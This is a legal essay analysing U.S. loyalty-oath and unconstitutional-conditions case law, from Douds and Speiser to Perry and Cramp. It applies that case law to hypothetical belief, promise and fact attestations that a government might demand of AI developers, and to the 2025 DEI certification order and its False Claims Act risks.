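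A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court came closer to Marshall's position a year later, in *Cole v. Richardson* (1972). Boston State Hospital had dismissed a research sociologist because she would not take the oath that Massachusetts required of public employees. The oath required her to swear to "uphold and defend" the federal and state constitutions and to "oppose the overthrow" of either government by force or by illegal or unconstitutional methods.

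Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for four of the seven justices who took part, summarized the Court's earlier oath cases. He wrote that governments may not make a job depend on an oath that impinges on First Amendment rights, such as one about political beliefs. They also may not make employees swear that they have not engaged, or will not engage, in protected speech. They may ask about membership of a group with illegal purposes only if the question is limited to people who know of those purposes and intend to further them. Burger's statement about belief oaths is hard to reconcile with what Vinson wrote about belief. But the outcome of Burger's case did not depend on a belief clause, and his summary was about public jobs, not other benefits.

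Burger upheld the Massachusetts oath because he read it as a promise. He said an employee who swore to "oppose" an overthrow was committing herself only to live by the constitutional system and not to use illegal force against it, and had no duty to fight an overthrow. Since nobody has a constitutional right to overthrow the government by force, she gave up no right by promising not to.

Massachusetts had described the oath differently in the trial court, where its lawyer said that someone who swore to support the constitutions had a larger duty to resist an overthrow than an ordinary citizen, and that someone who also swore to "oppose" one had a larger duty still. Marshall, dissenting, took this as proof that nobody could know what the words required. The majority had in effect saved the oath by reading it as a weaker promise than the state thought it was asking for. A *Cornell Law Review*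 note on the decision was titled *Vagueness Standard Relaxed for "Affirmative" Oaths*.

An affirmative oath can still concern belief. In *Socialist Workers Party v. Martin*, the court applied *Barnette* to an oath for election candidates. It found that making candidates swear that they "believe in and approve of" a political idea was at least as objectionable as making an employee deny a belief.

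### Five kinds of statement

These cases suggest sorting attestations by what the signer says before asking what the signer gets in return. The table lists five kinds, including belief attestations and commitment attestations (promises).

| Kind | Example for an AI developer | How the oath cases bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | "We believe advanced AI could cause human extinction." | No majority upheld the *Douds* belief clause, and *Cole* disapproves of such oaths for public jobs |
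| Affiliation | "None of our officers belongs to a group that campaigns to halt AI development." | *Douds* upheld the party clause; *Cole* protects members who do not share a group's illegal purpose |
| Past conduct | "We have never released a model without running test Y." | *Cole* objects if the conduct was protected speech or membership |
| Promise | "We will run test Y before release." | *Cole* upheld a promise to act lawfully, but objects to promises to give up protected speech |
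| Present fact | "Model M passed test Y." | None of these cases concerned such a statement, and it asks for no opinion |

One sentence can contain several of these kinds of statement. Florida had also asked its employees to swear that they "have not and will not" lend the Communist Party their "aid, support, advice, counsel or influence". The U.S. Supreme Court listed this clause among those a lower court had already struck down. The clause combines a statement about the past with a promise, and "advice" and "influence" cover a good deal of ordinary speech. A court would need to separate the parts before judging them.

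The opposite of the extinction sentence is also a belief attestation, and it is no easier to defend. A government that thinks talk of extinction is holding back American industry has no more right to a signed denial than a worried government has to a signed confession of alarm. The exact wording does affect who can sign, however. Someone who has not made up their mind can truthfully say "we do not believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction", because they lack the belief. They cannot truthfully say "we believe that advanced AI could not cause human extinction". (Whether a company can hold a belief at all is a separate question, but its officers can.)

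A statement can mention belief without being a belief attestation. An engineer who certifies that "to the best of my knowledge and belief, model M passed test Y" is reporting a fact and admitting that she might be mistaken. "Advanced AI is an extinction risk" doesn't mention belief and is worded as a present fact, but anyone who signs it is giving an opinion, because no test result could settle it today.

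A promise to run test Y is the easiest case to defend. It goes further than the promise in *Cole* because it requires a particular act, but the signer can keep it while thinking the test is a waste of time. A useful check on any commitment attestation is whether someone who disagreed with the policy behind it could sign honestly and then comply. A developer who promised not to publish research suggesting that its models are dangerous would fail this check as soon as it had such research to publish, and would be giving up protected speech. A promise to adopt a policy can also conceal a declaration of belief, as critics said of the rule requiring groups that receive federal AIDS money to have a policy opposing prostitution.

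### Promises to be "safety-minded" or "free of ideological bias"

Suppose a form contains the sentence "the company will be safety-minded". It is worded as a promise, but it describes an attitude without specifying anything the company must do. A court that followed *Cole* might read it generously, as a promise to obey whatever safety rules lawfully apply. The sentence would then add little to the company's existing duties.

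A court might also find "safety-minded" too vague to use, since it is hardly more precise than a promise in a 1967 Massachusetts case that Douglas cited in his *Cole* dissent. An assistant professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology faced an oath that included a promise to "faithfully discharge" his duties to the best of his ability. The state's highest court struck the oath down, finding this "altogether too vague a standard to enforce judicially".

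Much would depend on how officials used the phrase "safety-minded". Burger stressed that Massachusetts had not prosecuted anyone under its oath since enacting it in 1948, and said that a record of prosecutions or threats might raise a different question. The phrase would be close to a formality if an agency never acted on it. But an agency that cut off a laboratory's processor time because the director had written an article mocking fears about AI would be using the promise to test opinions.

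The meaning of "free of ideological bias" depends even more on context. "Our staff are free of ideological bias" is a statement about people's minds, while "Model M is free of ideological bias" is about a product and could be a statement of fact if the form included a way to measure bias. For example, an agency might give the model pairs of questions that differ only in which political party they mention, and require it to refuse both versions about equally often. The developer could then certify the result even if it thought the measure was bad.

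If the form doesn't say how bias will be measured, the developer has to guess what the agency counts as bias. People disagree about this along political lines, and one official may find an answer neutral that the next finds slanted. Frankfurter's complaint about the word "unconstitutional" is stronger here, because no court decides what is biased the way courts decide what is unconstitutional. A developer that signed would be swearing to a judgement nobody had yet made, or accepting the official's politics as the standard of neutrality. Specifying the test in the form would mostly solve this problem, and the government would also learn more about the model.

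## When refusing a benefit counts as a penalty

Suppose a federal agency offers time on a public supercomputer to AI laboratories that sign a statement of belief, and the director of one laboratory refuses to sign. Under Supreme Court decisions including *Douds*, denying her the time can be a penalty even though she had no right to it and can still think what she likes. American judges had for decades accepted the opposite view. But the Court has never settled what to compare the director's position with when deciding whether she has lost anything.

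### The policeman who talked politics

New Bedford, Massachusetts, dismissed a policeman named McAuliffe for breaking a rule that restricted his political activities. He sued, and in *McAuliffe v. Mayor of New Bedford* (1892) the state's highest court ruled against him. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, wrote that McAuliffe might have a right to talk politics but had "no constitutional right to be a policeman". Holmes added that employees often agree to give up some freedom of speech, and that McAuliffe had taken the job on the city's terms. Three years later Holmes used similar reasoning against a preacher who had spoken on Boston Common without a permit from the mayor. He wrote that the legislature could forbid speeches in a public park, just as the owner of a house could forbid them indoors.

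This reasoning rests on two ideas, which the law professor Charles Reich described separately in *The New Property* (1964). The first is that a public benefit is a gift, so the government may give or withhold it as a private donor would. The second is that the power to withhold a benefit entirely includes the lesser power to grant it on any terms. Holmes also relied on consent, since McAuliffe knew the terms when he joined the police.

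The reasoning spread well beyond the police. In *The Demise of the Right-Privilege Distinction in Constitutional Law* (1968), the law professor William Van Alstyne counted more than 70 later cases that cited *McAuliffe*. The person claiming a constitutional right lost in 77% of them. Tennessee's highest court used the same reasoning in 1927 to reject the constitutional claims of John Scopes, a schoolteacher who had broken the state's ban on teaching evolution.

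In *Barsky v. Board of Regents* (1954), the US Supreme Court called a doctor's licence a "privilege". New York had suspended the licence because the doctor had been convicted of refusing to give papers to a congressional committee, though nobody had shown that this affected his medical work. Van Alstyne thought the Court had misapplied Holmes's idea. The doctor was in private practice and had not asked the state for a job or money. If a licence counts as a gift, the government can attach whatever terms it likes to almost any regulated activity.

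Justice George Sutherland had already given the main argument against the theory that the greater power includes the lesser in 1926, in *Frost*, the case about the private haulier. He wrote that if a state could make people give up one constitutional right in return for a favour, it could make them give up all of them. A city may close its swimming pool, but that does not mean it may open the pool to Republicans only, because choosing among swimmers by their politics is a different power and in some ways a more dangerous one.

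Holmes, who dissented in *Frost*, also had a point. Some conditions are reasonable because of what the person does for the government. For example, a police department may need to ask an officer how he handled an arrest, even though it could not make an ordinary citizen answer the same question.

### A tax exemption for veterans who signed

The U.S. Supreme Court answered the privilege theory most fully in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). California gave veterans a property tax exemption, which they claimed each year on a standard form. In November 1952 the state's voters amended its constitution to deny tax exemptions to anyone who advocated overthrowing the federal or state government by force or other unlawful means, or supporting a foreign government against the United States in a conflict. In 1954 the state added an oath to the form, requiring applicants to swear that they advocated neither.

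Two World War II veterans crossed out the oath before filing their forms, and the local tax assessors refused them the exemption for that reason alone. One of them, Lawrence Speiser, was a lawyer and argued the case himself. He won by seven votes to one, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Speiser v. Randall (1958)*.

The assessors argued that the exemption was a "privilege" or "bounty", so refusing it could not infringe anyone's freedom of speech. Justice William Brennan called this "plainly mistaken". He wrote that refusing an exemption to people because of what they say penalises them for saying it and deters them as much as a fine would. Even the California courts had accepted that conditions on a gratuity must be reasonable.

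Brennan cited *Douds* in support. He said the Court had found a restraint on speech there even though the unions had lost only their access to the labour board. This simplified the case, because Vinson had also relied on other freedoms the unions lost. So in 1958 the Court was already using *Douds* to support a broader rule than Vinson had needed.

Brennan objected to how California decided who had engaged in advocacy that barred them from an exemption. The state's highest court had read the amendment as covering only speech that the state could punish as a crime. Brennan assumed, without deciding, that California could deny exemptions for such speech.

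Even after a veteran signed the oath, an assessor who doubted it could question him and refuse the exemption. The veteran then had to go to court and prove that he did not advocate the forbidden things. Brennan reasoned that any method of finding facts produces some mistakes, and that the side with the burden of proof suffers more of them. The boundary between lawful and unlawful advocacy is also hard to locate. A man who has to prove that his speech is lawful will therefore "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and avoid saying things he has a right to say. The Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required the state to prove that the veterans had engaged in criminal speech. Because the whole procedure was defective, the veterans did not even have to sign the oath.

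Black and Douglas would have gone further. Black called the scheme a tax on belief and expression, and listed others who faced similar oaths, including hunters, boxers and junk dealers. Douglas quoted Alexander Hamilton, who wrote in 1784 that such a law would trouble honest people and "hold out a bribe to perjury".

### How the Court told the veterans from the union officers

California relied on *Douds* and on cases about oaths for public employees and election candidates. Brennan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, gave two reasons for treating the veterans differently.

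One difference was purpose. Congress had aimed section 9(h) at political strikes, and a Communist who loses his union post can no longer call one. California argued that disloyal veterans were especially dangerous because veterans have special influence in their communities. But a veteran who loses a tax exemption is still a veteran and keeps that influence, so taking the exemption away could do nothing except discourage speech.

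The other reason was that the veteran had to prove his case throughout the process, and his oath was only one step in it. The Board, by contrast, accepted a union officer's affidavit, and an officer accused of lying in it had all the protections of a criminal trial.

Justice Tom Clark, the only dissenter, still defended the view that the benefit was a gift. He wrote that California would take no action against the veterans and was merely declining to act for them. In his view, the state could reasonably refuse to subsidise people who turned against it. He also read California's law differently from the majority. In 1956 the Court had held that prosecution was the only remedy for a false union affidavit. Clark saw no difference between the two procedures, and thought that a signed oath would have settled the matter in California too.

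Clark's best point was that Brennan's first distinction, about the purpose of the law, had little to do with the burden of proof. A law's purpose bears on whether a state may ask for an oath at all, and Brennan had said he was leaving that question open. Clark was right, and the distinction makes more sense as a sign that Brennan doubted the oath itself.

Under Brennan's second distinction, an attestation is easier to defend if officials have to accept the signature, but then it excludes only people who don't hold the stated belief and won't lie about it. If officials may disbelieve a developer that signs and make it prove what opinions it advocates, they are using the kind of procedure that the Court rejected. An agency can still make a developer prove that its model passed a safety test, because that requirement isn't directed at opinions.

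### From Saturday work to a Texas college

Five years later, Brennan wrote the majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963). Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist, worked at a textile mill in South Carolina. Her church observes the Sabbath on Saturday, so when the mill moved to a six-day week in 1959, she refused to work Saturdays and lost her job. Three other mills in the area had no five-day work for her. South Carolina denied her unemployment benefits because she had turned down suitable work. The state's highest court said this did not restrict her religious freedom, since she could still follow her conscience.

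Brennan disagreed. The state was making Sherbert choose between her religion and her benefits, which he thought burdened her as much as a fine for worshipping on Saturday. He rejected the argument that benefits were only a privilege, writing that it was "too late in the day to doubt" that conditions on a benefit can infringe freedom of religion and expression. The first case he cited for this was *Douds*, at the page where Vinson had declined to treat section 9(h) as the mere withdrawal of a privilege. In a footnote, he quoted Vinson's example of the armbands.

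*Douds* upheld an anti-Communist oath, but it became an authority against the privilege theory, which the government had used to defend the oath. A developer that loses a benefit for refusing to sign a belief attestation could cite *Douds* against that theory. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the Court cut back what it had said in *Sherbert* about religious exemptions from general laws, but it did not bring back the privilege theory.

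The rule lawyers usually quote comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Robert Sindermann had taught in the Texas state college system for ten years, the last four of them at Odessa Junior College on one-year contracts. As president of a teachers' association, he testified before the state legislature. He also supported making Odessa a four-year college, which its Board of Regents opposed, and his name appeared on a newspaper advertisement criticising the regents. In May 1969 the regents decided not to renew his contract. They issued a press release accusing him of insubordination but gave him no hearing.

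A trial judge dismissed his case because he had no right to another contract. The Supreme Court held that the lack of such a right did not defeat his claim. The government can refuse a benefit for many reasons, Justice Potter Stewart wrote, but it may not do so "on a basis that infringes his constitutionally protected interests", especially freedom of speech. Otherwise it could withhold benefits to get results it had no power to order directly.

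Stewart said the Court had followed this principle for at least a quarter of a century. The earliest public employment case he cited was *United Public Workers v. Mitchell* (1947), which the employees lost. For many years, the justices rejected the privilege theory but often still upheld the condition.

Sindermann had not yet won either. The regents denied that they had acted because of his criticism, so he still had to prove that they had. His was a retaliation claim, a claim that the government took adverse action because of protected speech. Someone who refuses to sign an attestation usually has less to prove. If an agency rejects an application because a signature is missing, as the assessors did in *Speiser*, the reason is already clear.

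### What became of the union oath

In 1959 Congress replaced section 9(h) with section 504 of a new labour law. Section 504 made it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, for a member of the Communist Party to serve as a union officer or hold most other union jobs. The ban continued for five years after a person left the party.

Congress had moved from the middle ground Vinson described to outright prohibition. The new law was better for officers in one respect, because they no longer had to swear to anything and a prosecutor had to prove their party membership to a jury.

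The test case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Brown* (1965). Archie Brown was a San Francisco longshoreman who had been an open Communist for more than 25 years. His local union elected him to its executive board in 1959, 1960 and 1961. The government did not accuse him of proposing a political strike or anything else illegal, and the trial judge refused to let him show that the union had not been in a strike since 1948. He was sentenced to six months in prison.

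The Supreme Court ruled for Brown by five votes to four because it considered section 504 a bill of attainder. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress may make general rules but must let the courts decide who has broken them. Congress could bar people from union office for conduct that made them likely to call political strikes, but it could not decide for itself that Communists were those people.

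The government relied on the banking law that Vinson had cited in *Douds*, which kept underwriters off bank boards. Warren answered that holding both jobs would tempt anyone to misuse the bank, but that not all Communists shared the party's aims, so membership did not simply mean that someone was likely to call a political strike. Justice Byron White, who dissented, replied that not every underwriter would misuse a bank either, so both laws rested on what members of a group were likely to do.

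White was right that the two laws were alike in this way. Warren's better answer was that legislatures had mostly used bills of attainder against political groups they thought dangerous, and underwriters are not such a group.

The justices disagreed about what the ruling did to *Douds*. Warren said *Douds* did not necessarily control the case, because a Communist who left the party was free of section 9(h) at once, but not of section 504. But he rejected Vinson's view that a law meant to prevent future harm is not a punishment, and said Vinson had misread an earlier case. White, dissenting, called *Douds* "obviously overruled", and Van Alstyne thought it was overruled in effect.

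They were right about bills of attainder, but the majority in *Brown* expressly declined to decide whether section 504 violated the First Amendment. The decision therefore left Vinson's free speech reasoning formally in place, including his rejection of the privilege theory, though it weakened the banking comparison on which part of that reasoning depended. Because section 9(h) no longer existed, no union could ask the Court to reconsider the rest.

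### Worse off than whom?

Vinson's baseline in *Douds* was the position a union would have been in if Congress had never created the Board. By the same test, the people in the later cases had lost nothing. If California had never created the exemption, Speiser would have paid the full property tax. If South Carolina had never set up unemployment insurance, Sherbert would have received no benefits. The Court instead used as its baseline what each would have received by signing the oath or agreeing to work on Saturdays. It did not acknowledge the change, and it cited *Douds* in support.

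Reich gave a reason to distrust Vinson's baseline. People pay for public benefits through their taxes, which leaves them less money to provide for themselves. In some fields, such as airports, the government is the only supplier. Someone who is refused a benefit is therefore not really where they would have been if the programme had never existed.

The second baseline also has a problem, because every condition leaves those who fail it worse off than those who meet it. Clark pointed out in *Speiser* that federal tax law disallows some business deductions that would undermine state policy. He cited a case in which a haulage company could not deduct its fines for overweight lorries. The company paid more tax, but it had no constitutional right to drive overweight lorries. Anyone using the second baseline therefore also has to explain which losses the Constitution forbids.

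### Why agreeing to a condition may not make it lawful

Van Alstyne criticized Holmes's sentence about the policeman. Even if the city owes nobody a job, it does not follow that it may require people to give up constitutional rights to get one. The sentence also fails to explain why the job has no legal protection. In 1918 Holmes defined a right as a prediction that the state will use force against people who infringe it. By that definition, "McAuliffe has no right to the job" means only that the courts will not help him, so it cannot be their reason for refusing. Van Alstyne also rejected the comparison with a private employer, because the Fourteenth Amendment binds states and makes no exception for states that act as employers. By 1968 governments also controlled far more jobs and housing than in 1892, so exclusion did people more harm.

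Van Alstyne concluded that courts should protect people's interest in public jobs, housing and education against any unreasonable rule, even one that has nothing to do with speech. The Court did not go that far in *Perry*. Apart from his free speech claim, Sindermann could demand a hearing only if the college's rules or practices gave him a legitimate claim to keep his job. Van Alstyne's test also has the same weakness as Vinson's balancing in *Douds*, because a judge who thinks the danger is serious enough can find almost any condition reasonable.

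Kathleen Sullivan, in *Unconstitutional Conditions* (1989), focused on the pressure that conditions put on rights. She argued that coercion cannot explain the doctrine by itself, because calling an offer coercive assumes a baseline. In her view, constitutional liberties protect individuals and also limit the government's power over society as a whole. A government that attaches conditions to benefits can gain power over private choices, favour people who make the choices it likes, and leave those who depend on benefits with fewer rights than everyone else. She therefore wanted courts to apply their strictest test to any condition whose main purpose or effect is to push people towards the government's preferred use of a protected liberty.

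This fits belief attestations well, because a form that rewards one answer pushes people towards it. It is harder to apply when the government funds one thing and not another. A grant for AI safety research also draws researchers towards a subject that officials prefer, but few people would say it violates the rights of everyone who studies something else. Deciding when encouragement becomes pressure seems to require a baseline again.

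Richard Epstein's *Unconstitutional Conditions, State Power, and the Limits of Consent* (1988) starts from bargaining. Both parties to a deal usually expect to gain, so their consent is normally a good reason to let it stand. But the government is often a monopolist. The haulier in *Frost*, for example, could not take his lorries to a competing road network. People may also sign because they expect their rivals to sign, even though all of them would have refused if they could have acted together. If a condition is forbidden, the government must either offer the benefit without it or withhold the benefit, and often it will still offer it.

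Epstein's account explains why a condition on permission to release a model would be more worrying than one on processor time, which private companies also sell. It explains *Perry* less well. Texas was not the only employer of college teachers, yet the Court protected Sindermann without asking whether he could find work elsewhere. The argument about rivals may matter more for AI developers, since a company that would rather not sign may sign anyway because its competitors will get the computing power if it refuses.

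Philip Hamburger, in *Purchasing Submission* (2021), objected to giving consent so much weight. He argued that the Constitution limits the government's power and that one person cannot expand that power by signing a form. Conditions also let officials control people without a binding law or a court case. On this view, if Congress may not order developers to profess an opinion, a developer's agreement to profess it makes no difference.

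But people do validly give up some rights. Defendants who plead guilty give up a jury trial, and intelligence officers agree not to publish secrets. Hamburger accepted that consent can sometimes show that the government has stayed within its limits, as when a person agrees to a search. The difficulty is deciding which rights consent can affect in this way. His concern about the government bypassing legislatures applies only partly to the oaths discussed here, because Congress enacted section 9(h) and California's voters approved the amendment behind the veterans' oath. His concern about bypassing courts applies better, because both oaths imposed a loss on people who had not been tried.

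### One laboratory under two baselines

In the laboratory director's case, suppose the agency has 20 awards of one million processor-hours each. Sixty laboratories apply, and reviewers rank hers eighth. The form contains the sentence "We believe advanced AI could cause human extinction." She refuses to sign, so the agency gives her award to the laboratory ranked 21st. Her laboratory's own machines provide 200,000 processor-hours a year.

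Under Vinson's baseline, the agency has refused a gift, because the laboratory would have the same 200,000 hours it has now if the government had never set up the programme.

The answer changes if the government paid for the programme by ending grants the laboratory had used to rent 300,000 hours a year from a private supplier. The laboratory is then 300,000 hours below the baseline and can make up the loss only by signing. Unions that refused to file similarly lost the freedom to agree to a union shop. Competition could also leave the laboratory worse off, even if it kept its grants. Twenty other laboratories now have a million extra hours each, and they may attract its staff or publish its planned experiments first. Reich observed that when the government subsidises one part of the economy, other parts must seek help too.

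Using the Court's baseline from *Speiser* and *Sherbert*, we compare what the laboratory received with what it would have received if the director had signed. It has lost a million hours of computing time. If an hour costs $2 to rent, refusing to sign has cost the laboratory as much as a $2 million fine.

If the form replaced the sentence about extinction with "We will run test Y before release," a laboratory that refused to sign would also lose a million hours. But developers have no general constitutional right to skip a safety test, so the rule in *Perry* is unlikely to help the laboratory. The second baseline measures the loss, and a court still has to consider what the laboratory was asked to sign to decide whether that loss is lawful.

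Under Vinson's baseline, the agency might be able to require a signed opinion on any subject, as long as the new programme left everyone outside it no worse off than before. Holmes's reasoning about the policeman led to the same result. After *Sherbert* and *Perry*, a court is unlikely to accept that. The agency would do better to argue that the statement helps to define the work it is paying for, although it is hard to see why researchers must fear extinction to do good work on a public machine.

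## What signing under penalty adds

An agency that wants laboratories to run test Y on their models can make the test a term of the award and stop paying any laboratory that skips it. It can also require the laboratory's director to sign a statement that the laboratory ran it. If she signs and the laboratory skipped the test, she has both broken the term and made a false statement, which may carry a much heavier penalty.

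The director knows whether her laboratory ran test Y, but she may not know whether its model is "safe", because the word has no agreed meaning. If she takes her signature seriously, she may refuse to sign even though she has done nothing wrong, while a less careful director signs and gets the money.

### Vinson's answer to the complaint about vague words

The unions in *Douds* complained that "affiliated", "supports" and "illegal or unconstitutional methods" had no clear meaning. Vinson answered that vague criminal laws are unfair because they put people on trial without fair warning. He thought this could not happen to a union officer, because the only crime was making a false statement "knowingly and willfully". An officer who misread the affidavit in good faith had not lied, and Vinson wrote in his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court that "no honest, untainted interpretation of those words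 is punishable". Only Reed and Burton joined this part of the opinion.

Frankfurter thought this protection was too weak. An officer accused of lying would have to hope that the judge kept the case from the jury, that the jury acquitted him, or that a higher court reversed the conviction. Vinson's answer also didn't help an officer who refused to sign because he was unsure what the words covered.

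### Cramp and Baggett

A teacher named Cramp took the Florida clause about never having lent the Communist Party "support" or "influence" to the Supreme Court. In 1959 officials in Orange County discovered that he had worked there for more than nine years without signing the oath. He refused to sign it and sued. He told the court that he had never helped the party, as he understood the words, and that he was not afraid of a perjury charge. But other people could reasonably understand the words differently.

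All the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him in *Cramp v. Board of Public Instruction of Orange County* (1961). Justice Potter Stewart pointed out that Communist candidates had once appeared legally on many ballots, and asked whether someone who had voted for one could sign the oath. He asked the same about a lawyer who had represented the party, a journalist who had defended its constitutional rights, and anyone who had backed a cause knowing that the party backed it too.

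Florida's highest court had tried to save the oath by reading the word "knowingly" into it. This did not help, because the journalist knows what he wrote and whom he was defending, but not whether "support" covers it. Vinson had required more, since an officer was guilty only if he knew that his statement was false, which he couldn't know without understanding it.

*Cramp* therefore does not directly contradict *Douds*. Stewart also noted that Florida's clause, unlike a question about party membership, contained nothing objectively measurable. But he trusted officials' good sense much less than Vinson did. He wrote that "prosecutors too are human" and that the oath might weigh most on people with the most sensitive consciences. He counted the choice between signing and dismissal as part of the harm, so a teacher did not have to wait for a prosecution before suing.

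In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to promises. Staff and students at the University of Washington challenged two state oaths. The 1931 oath required teachers to promise to promote respect for the flag and American institutions through their teaching and example. The 1955 oath required state employees to swear that they were not "subversive", a term that covered teaching or advising others to commit acts intended to overthrow or alter the constitutional form of government by force. The Court found both oaths too vague. It held that a state may not make employees choose between losing their jobs and making a vague promise that puts them at risk of a perjury charge.

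There is some evidence that careful people do refuse to sign vague oaths. The teacher who sued in *Elfbrandt v. Russell* (1966), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Arizona oath, was a Quaker who had refused to sign because she did not know what the oath meant. The University of California dismissed 31 faculty members in 1950 for refusing to sign an anti-Communist oath, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Baggett v. Bullitt*. One of them, the physicist David Saxon, later became the university's president. The California dismissals are weaker evidence about vague wording because many of the professors objected to any political test for the job, however clearly worded.

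In *Cole*, the 1972 case about the Massachusetts oath, Burger, writing for the Court, cited Vinson's answer in *Douds* and said that nobody would be punished without warning, because perjury is a knowing lie. The lower court had assumed that Massachusetts could also punish an employee who failed to "live up" to the oath. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in a footnote. An employee who meant her promise when she made it but broke it later had not committed perjury.

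Douglas, dissenting, said it made no difference whether a person who refused an invalid oath faced a criminal penalty or lost her job, as the Massachusetts sociologist had. He was right that a rule protecting honest signers doesn't protect people who refuse. The majority's best reply is that it had read the oath as a promise to obey the law, which leaves a careful person little to worry about. That reply would not have justified the oaths in *Cramp* or *Baggett*, neither of which the Court overruled.

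### What happened when an officer lied

By June 1951 union officers had filed 232,000 affidavits with the NLRB, and some were false. Did a union lose access to the Board if an officer's affidavit was false, or did the false affidavit only expose the officer to prosecution?

Maurice Travis was an officer of the International Union of Mine, Mill and Smelter Workers. When the union accused an employer of refusing to bargain, the employer replied that Travis had lied in his affidavit. The Board investigated and found that the affidavit he filed in August 1949 was false, and that the members had known this and kept re-electing him. It then denied the union the benefits of federal labor law. In *Leedom v. International Union* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Board had no power to do this.

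Justice Douglas gave three main reasons:

- **Text.** Section 9(h) named only one penalty for a false affidavit, which was prosecution.
- **History.** Both houses of Congress had first passed bills that turned on whether officers really were Communists. The Board would then have had to investigate every officer whose word someone challenged. The final version turned on whether the officers had filed.
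- **Fairness.** Cutting off the union would punish its members, who might have been deceived too.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Meat Cutters v. Labor Board* (1956), decided on the same day, went further. A jury had convicted Ben Gold, president of the International Fur and Leather Workers Union, of filing a false affidavit in 1950. The union re-elected him anyway, and the Board declared that it no longer complied with section 9(h). The Court held that the union still kept its access.

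These rulings were sensible readings of the statute, but they perversely meant that a union lost the Board's help if its Communist president honestly refused to sign, and kept it if he signed and lied, even after a jury had convicted him. The members of a union like Gold's therefore had little reason to want an honest officer.

The officer himself risked prison and a fine of up to $10,000. He also could not lie first and challenge the affidavit later. A union officer named Bryson, convicted in 1955 of falsely denying any affiliation with the Communist Party, argued in the 1960s that section 9(h) was unconstitutional. A trial judge agreed and set the conviction aside, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it in *Bryson v. United States* (1969). The Court reasoned that a citizen may refuse to answer an improper question but may not answer it with a deliberate lie. Someone who thinks an attestation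 is unconstitutional should therefore refuse it or sue, as Cramp did.

### The diversity certificate of 2025

The closest modern equivalent to section 9(h) is Executive Order 14173, which covers far more organisations. President Trump signed the order, which targets diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, on 21 January 2025. It directs every federal agency to put two terms into every contract and grant. The wording appears in the appeals court opinion attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

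Under one term, the recipient certifies that none of its DEI programmes breaks "any applicable Federal anti-discrimination laws". Under the other, it agrees that its compliance with those laws "in all respects" is "material to the government's payment decisions" for the purposes of the False Claims Act. Agencies have added such certificates to their grants and contracts, and recipients are unsure how much risk the certificates carry, according to Ropes & Gray's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Executive Order Requiring Antidiscrimination* (2026).

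Under the False Claims Act of 1863, someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement material to one, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025 the penalty was between about $14,300 and $28,600. A private person, often an employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered.

A false statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence payment, or could influence it. If a contractor falsely says that its office has blue carpets, the statement is not material, because no agency would refuse to pay over that. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called the test demanding. It said that an agency cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment, and that an agency's decision to pay despite knowing of a violation is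 strong evidence that the violation was not material.

The executive order tries to settle the matter in advance by making recipients agree that every part of their compliance is material. After *Escobar*, a court could treat this agreement as strong but not conclusive evidence. A laboratory that signs would still find it harder to argue later that the agency would not have cared about a small violation.

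Suppose an AI laboratory signs the certificate to get a $2 million contract and sends the agency eight invoices of $250,000 each. A court later finds that one of the laboratory's recruitment programmes broke antidiscrimination law and that the laboratory knew this when it signed.

| What the court finds | Three times the loss | Penalties on eight invoices | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government lost the whole $2 million | $6,000,000 | $114,400 to $228,800 | About $6.1 to $6.2 million |
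| The government lost $200,000 | $600,000 | $114,400 to $228,800 | About $0.7 to $0.8 million |
| The government lost nothing | $0 | $114,400 to $228,800 | About $0.1 to $0.2 million |
| The false statement was not material | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The laboratory would argue that the government got the software it paid for and lost nothing. That is a good argument for a contract that produced something useful, but a weaker one for a research grant. In *United States ex rel. Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York treated an entire training grant as the government's loss, because the government could have given the money to someone who would have used it as promised.

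The Act also gives signers less protection than Vinson described. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance of the truth, and the government need only prove its case on the balance of probabilities. The organisation bears the loss, whereas a false section 9(h) affidavit put only the officer at risk.

### The court rulings on the certificate

The City of Baltimore, the American Association of University Professors and an association of university diversity officers challenged the order in Maryland. Judge Adam Abelson ruled that the certificate probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it nationwide on 21 February 2025. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, suspended his injunction on 14 March and vacated it on 6 February 2026, according to Duane Morris' *What 4th Circ.-Approved DEI Ban Means for Employers*.

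Before reaching the merits, the appeals court had to decide whether the certificate harmed the challengers. Chief Judge Albert Diaz said it did, because it gave them a "lose-lose-lose choice". They could change their programmes so that they felt able to sign, leave them unchanged and risk signing a false certification, or give up federal money. He thought an ordinary person in their place would avoid anything that arguably promoted DEI, even if it was lawful.

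Judge Allison Rushing agreed that the challengers could sue, but only because they would eventually have to make a certification. She thought their fear for their lawful speech was speculative, since the certificate covers only programmes that break the law. She reasoned that if the certificate deterred lawful speech, the antidiscrimination laws themselves would too, which nobody had claimed.

Her comparison leaves out the legal risk that signing adds. An employer that misjudges antidiscrimination law can already lose a lawsuit. If it has also signed the certificate, it may face a claim for three times the value of its contract, which one of its own employees can bring. That gives it more reason to avoid conduct anywhere near the limit of what the law allows. Brennan had the same worry about the veterans in *Speiser*, a case Rushing cited but thought did not apply.

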